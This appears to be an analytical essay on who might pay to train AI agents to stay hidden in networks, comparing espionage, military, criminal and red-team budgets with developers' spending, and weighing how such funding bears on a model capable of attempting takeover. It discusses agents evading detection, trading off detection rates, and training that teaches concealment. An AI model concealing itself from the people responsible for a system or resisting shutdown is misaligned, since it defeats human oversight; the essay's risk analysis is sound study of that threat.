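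A spy service has little reason to rely on an AI agent to avoid detection just to save wages. Suppose an agent would save $30,000 on an intrusion that yields $10,000 of information a day, but would raise the daily chance of detection from 1% to 2%. The expected value of the information would fall from $1 million to $500,000. The wage savings would cover the loss only if the agent's daily chance of detection were no higher than about 1.03%. Lowering the agent's chance of detection from 2% to 1% would be worth $500,000 per intrusion, so a service might pay for that improvement. Once an agent could avoid detection as well as a person, the service could also run far more intrusions than it has staff for.

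Armed forces are already using AI for more routine work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began in April with agents for a few roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since planned a full team of them. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people check all of the agents' work and decide task by task what the agents may do alone. The same command wants minimal oversight for ECHOTRIBBLE. Eubank also mentioned retraining agents that perform badly, but he didn't say whether that means changing the model or only its instructions.

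### How the sums compare

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out RAND's five levels of cyber operation. The budgets it gives are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Who works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
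| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

A level-4 operation's budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, so wages could use up nearly all of it and leave little for training an AI model. But the leading states can run more than 100 such operations a year, and RAND notes that they build capabilities once and use them many times. If a state spent $5 million adapting a model and used it in 100 operations, the model would cost $50,000 per operation, or 0.5% of each budget. For a criminal group, the same $5 million would be five times the entire budget of one level-3 operation.

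Commercial AI developers spend on a different scale. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now several years old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024.

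By comparison, ransomware losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were probably below $282 million, and the 2025 law that funded offensive cyber operations gave Cyber Command $250 million for AI. The Army's Project Griffin, a pilot to build AI agents that defend its networks, is worth only $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Larger sums go to military drones and vehicles, but that money does little to improve the general models that a takeover would involve.

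The Pentagon's best-known agreements with AI companies are also small compared with the companies' own spending. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was to run for two years, so even if the company received the full amount and spent all of it on training, the $100 million a year would add only 2% to its 2024 spending on research computing.

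### Why a small sum could still matter

A buyer whose money is small next to a developer's total budget can still greatly increase spending on a particular skill, because the developer may spend almost nothing on it. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on improving its models, including $500,000 on making agents harder to detect. A buyer who adds $5 million for that work raises the developer's total spending by 0.1% but its spending on stealth elevenfold.

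Adapting an existing model is also far cheaper than training a new one. In 2025 Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security firm Outflank, reported spending about $1,500 and three months adapting a small open-weight model to get malicious code past Microsoft's security software for companies. The model succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the general-purpose models he tested it against. The $1,500 excludes his time, which would probably have cost an employer tens of thousands of dollars. A single level-3 criminal operation could still afford the total.

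Avery's result shows that spending a small sum on one narrow part of concealment can improve it, but not that the same sum could pay to train an agent to stay hidden for a year. An attempt to get one file past one program clearly succeeds or fails within seconds, whereas staying hidden in a network takes continual judgement.

Progress at long-term hiding is also expensive to measure, because the less often an agent is detected, the more simulated days a developer needs to see an improvement. If a change halves an agent's daily detection rate from 5% to 2.5%, a developer would expect about 50 detections in 1,000 simulated days before the change and 25 after it, which is enough to see the difference. If the agent's rate is already 0.5%, the developer would need 10,000 simulated days to get the same numbers. The simulated defenders would also have to behave like real ones. A large espionage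 service has records of real intrusions that few companies could match, so its data might be worth more to a developer than its money.

### Contracts with leading AI companies

Government contracts cover the most capable models, including any that might become able to attempt a takeover. But governments have publicly asked mostly for permission and obedience.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how the Pentagon may use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted contract terms to prevent mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allows the government to forbid contractors and their suppliers to use Anthropic's products (Herbert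 Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

A California court struck down one of the designations in August. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

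The threat to Anthropic's sales to defence contractors may matter more to the company than a $200 million contract. A government can therefore influence an AI company by means other than spending. But the government was using that influence to remove limits on how it could use the model, which doesn't change how well the model can hide or survive.

The Pentagon has also tried to buy AI that rarely refuses requests, though accounts differ on whether the final contract required it. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a contract document with a clause requesting a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

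Making a model refuse less often doesn't make it more skilled. It does make the model more useful to whoever gives the orders, including a faction planning a coup, but a buyer who pays for fewer refusals isn't paying for a system that resists shutdown. Other contract terms favour honesty towards the operator. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes guidance that calls for models that put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and lets officials seek information about training and testing. The guidance is mainly meant to keep political bias out of the models' answers.

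OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities, so it is unclear whether a hacking agent would count as one.

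Spies also use the general models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, America's main electronic spying agency, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic developed that model for many kinds of customer. Many of the released Pentagon contracts are heavily redacted, so they don't rule out work on stealth. But the public evidence shows governments mainly adapting, and arguing over, models already built to meet commercial demand.

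### Offensive-security companies

Companies that sell hacking tools and security tests are closer to the skills in question, but they mostly build on other companies' models. XBOW, which raised $75 million in June 2025, sells AI agents that look for flaws in customers' software. Its agent reached the top of the American rankings on HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of flaws. In July, XBOW said it had improved the agent by alternating between Google's and Anthropic's models. Dreadnode, which raised $14 million in February 2025, makes tools for building and testing offensive AI agents.

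The American defence contractor Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model alone understates the danger, because the risk increasingly comes from the model together with its framework, tools and freedom to act. The reasoning is sound, although the company has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells cyber services to the government and recommends that the United States speed up work on both attack and defence.

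Money spent on agent frameworks can make an agent more dangerous without making the underlying model more dangerous. This has limited importance for takeover, because a system capable of seizing power could almost certainly write its own framework, and many good frameworks are already free. Commercial frameworks could still speed up the arrival of agents that operate with little help.

When these companies do train models, the results so far are mostly small and specialised, like Avery's. A small model that is excellent at disguising files could not run a takeover by itself. More plausibly, a security company could contribute indirectly by selling realistic practice networks to a leading AI developer, which might then use them to train its next general model. Rewarding that model for finding flaws would mostly teach it ordinary hacking, but rewarding it for going unnoticed would teach concealment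 to a model that was already very capable. The size of the trade in practice networks that reward stealth is unknown.

### State laboratories working in secret

A state could also train or adapt a model itself, without telling any supplier what it wanted. The Anthropic dispute gives states a reason to do this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any state that buys a foreign company's model has to worry about how the company trained it and what updates it could send.

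Starting from nothing and keeping up with the leading developers would cost billions of dollars a year. Some evidence suggests that even the Pentagon has not done this. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent. If the department had an equally good model of its own, it probably would not have needed months to move its classified work to other suppliers. An intelligence agency might still have one that Michael wouldn't mention.

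Starting from somebody else's model is much cheaper. Nevo estimates that stealing a model's weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Stealing training techniques would also help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later, which is the budget of one level-4 operation. By then, though, the victim would have a newer model.

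A state that obtained a leading model's weights could use its own hackers' records to train the model to stay hidden for months. The model would then be both broadly capable and unusually good at concealment, and no outside group would test it. Of the ways a buyer's money could affect a model capable of attempting a takeover, this one could change the model most, but it also has the least evidence. China's government-backed programmes to automate the search for software flaws show interest in offensive AI, but they aren't evidence that any state has trained a general model to hide.

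### Criminals and free frameworks

Criminals mostly connect a general model to a free framework and don't train their own. The chatbots they bought before agents became common also relied on general models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that two products sold as WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Some spies work similarly. Help Net Security describes a Chinese espionage group that used Google's Gemini to design a framework for automated attacks, and another that switched between several commercial models and combined them with ready-made hacking tools.

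Google regards the cost of the best models, and of the computers to run them, as one of the main barriers for these groups. One hacker broke into more than 100 companies' websites with about $5,000 of model use, but cheap models were good enough because the targets were poorly defended online shops. With a better model that cost 20 times as much per token, the same number of tokens would have cost about $100,000, or $1,000 per break-in, which may be more than many of those shops were worth to a thief.

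A group that struggles to pay for access to a leading model doesn't have the money to improve one. When it steals access, the victim pays the developer's bill, and the developer doesn't learn which capabilities the thief wants. Criminal use may even slow criminals down, because Google uses what it learns from watching them to improve the filters that block misuse.

Free models further weaken the case for training a specialised one. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap may be larger for hacking than for general tests, but a criminal who waits will still get a better model for free. The time spent building a specialised model also reduces its lead. If the build takes three months and free models would match the result at writing exploits five months after the build starts, the lead lasts only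 two months. If free models would need two years to match it at hiding, the lead lasts 21 months.

Gangs that want speed and scale therefore do best to wait for general progress in AI. Only a buyer that strongly wants concealment, or another skill that improves slowly in free models, has much reason to train its own model.

### What ordinary customers already fund

Software companies pay for AI that writes code quickly, works on many tasks in parallel and doesn't need constant correction. Their customers also want agents that can repair a server at night without waking anyone. These abilities make up much of what ransomware gangs and armies want from AI.

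Government purchases show how large ordinary demand is. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give civilian and other eligible agencies a 40% discount, which it thinks could save the government $1 billion, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). If the discount accounts for all of the saving, the agencies would pay about $1.5 billion, nearly twice the combined maximum of the Pentagon's four 2025 contracts. These agencies mostly want help with office work and software. The deal sets no minimum purchase, so they could spend much less.

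Military users often have worse tools than these customers. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems, where it wasn't possible to build agents. Michael praised Grok for being faster than its rivals, but the Pentagon was choosing among commercial products that were already fast, so it didn't pay to develop that speed.

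Ordinary demand pays for less of the reliability that a commander needs, because the agent must also work on unfamiliar equipment, without a connection, while an enemy feeds it false information. But companies already pay for some of the work on resisting deception, because criminals try to trick their agents every day.

Few ordinary customers want software that hides from the people responsible for a computer, so money from spies and other hackers matters more for concealment than for speed, scale or everyday reliability. But ordinary training can also produce some skill at concealment by accident, as the Hugging Face break-in suggested, though much less of the patience that a long intrusion requires.

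### Security testers who pay for stealth

Red teams, the hired attackers who test a company's defences, are the main exception. They can pay for concealment openly, but it is unclear how much they need.

Many security tests need no stealth. A customer who asks for a list of flaws in its website has agreed to the test and usually doesn't mind if it is conspicuous, so companies like XBOW can do well with agents that any watchful defender would notice. A red team exercise does need stealth, but often for weeks rather than months. The table compares a four-week exercise with a spy's open-ended stay, assuming a constant daily chance of detection.

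| Daily detection rate | Chance of finishing a four-week exercise unnoticed | Average length of a spy's stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 days |
| 2.5% | 50% | 40 days |
| 1% | 76% | 100 days |
| 0.5% | 87% | 200 days |
| 0.25% | 93% | 400 days |

Red teams gain a lot from reducing the rate from 5% to 1%, and they might well fund that improvement without espionage money. Going from 0.5% to 0.25% adds only six percentage points to their chance of success but doubles the spy's stay. If a developer reaches the first few improvements through ordinary security testing, espionage money matters mainly for the last ones, which are also the most expensive to measure.

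Red teams also tell their customers afterwards how they stayed hidden, whereas spy services keep their methods secret for as long as they can. Customers pay for that explanation as much as for the intrusion, and defenders learn from it which signs to look for. Stealth methods funded this way therefore tend to become less effective.

Defensive spending could raise detection rates everywhere while also making the trained models themselves harder to detect. Project Griffin's agents are supposed to detect and deceive intruders, and private companies want much the same thing. A model trained to recognise intruders learns what gives them away, which is also what an intruder needs to know to avoid notice. Nobody has published a measurement of whether this training does more to improve detection or to help models evade it.
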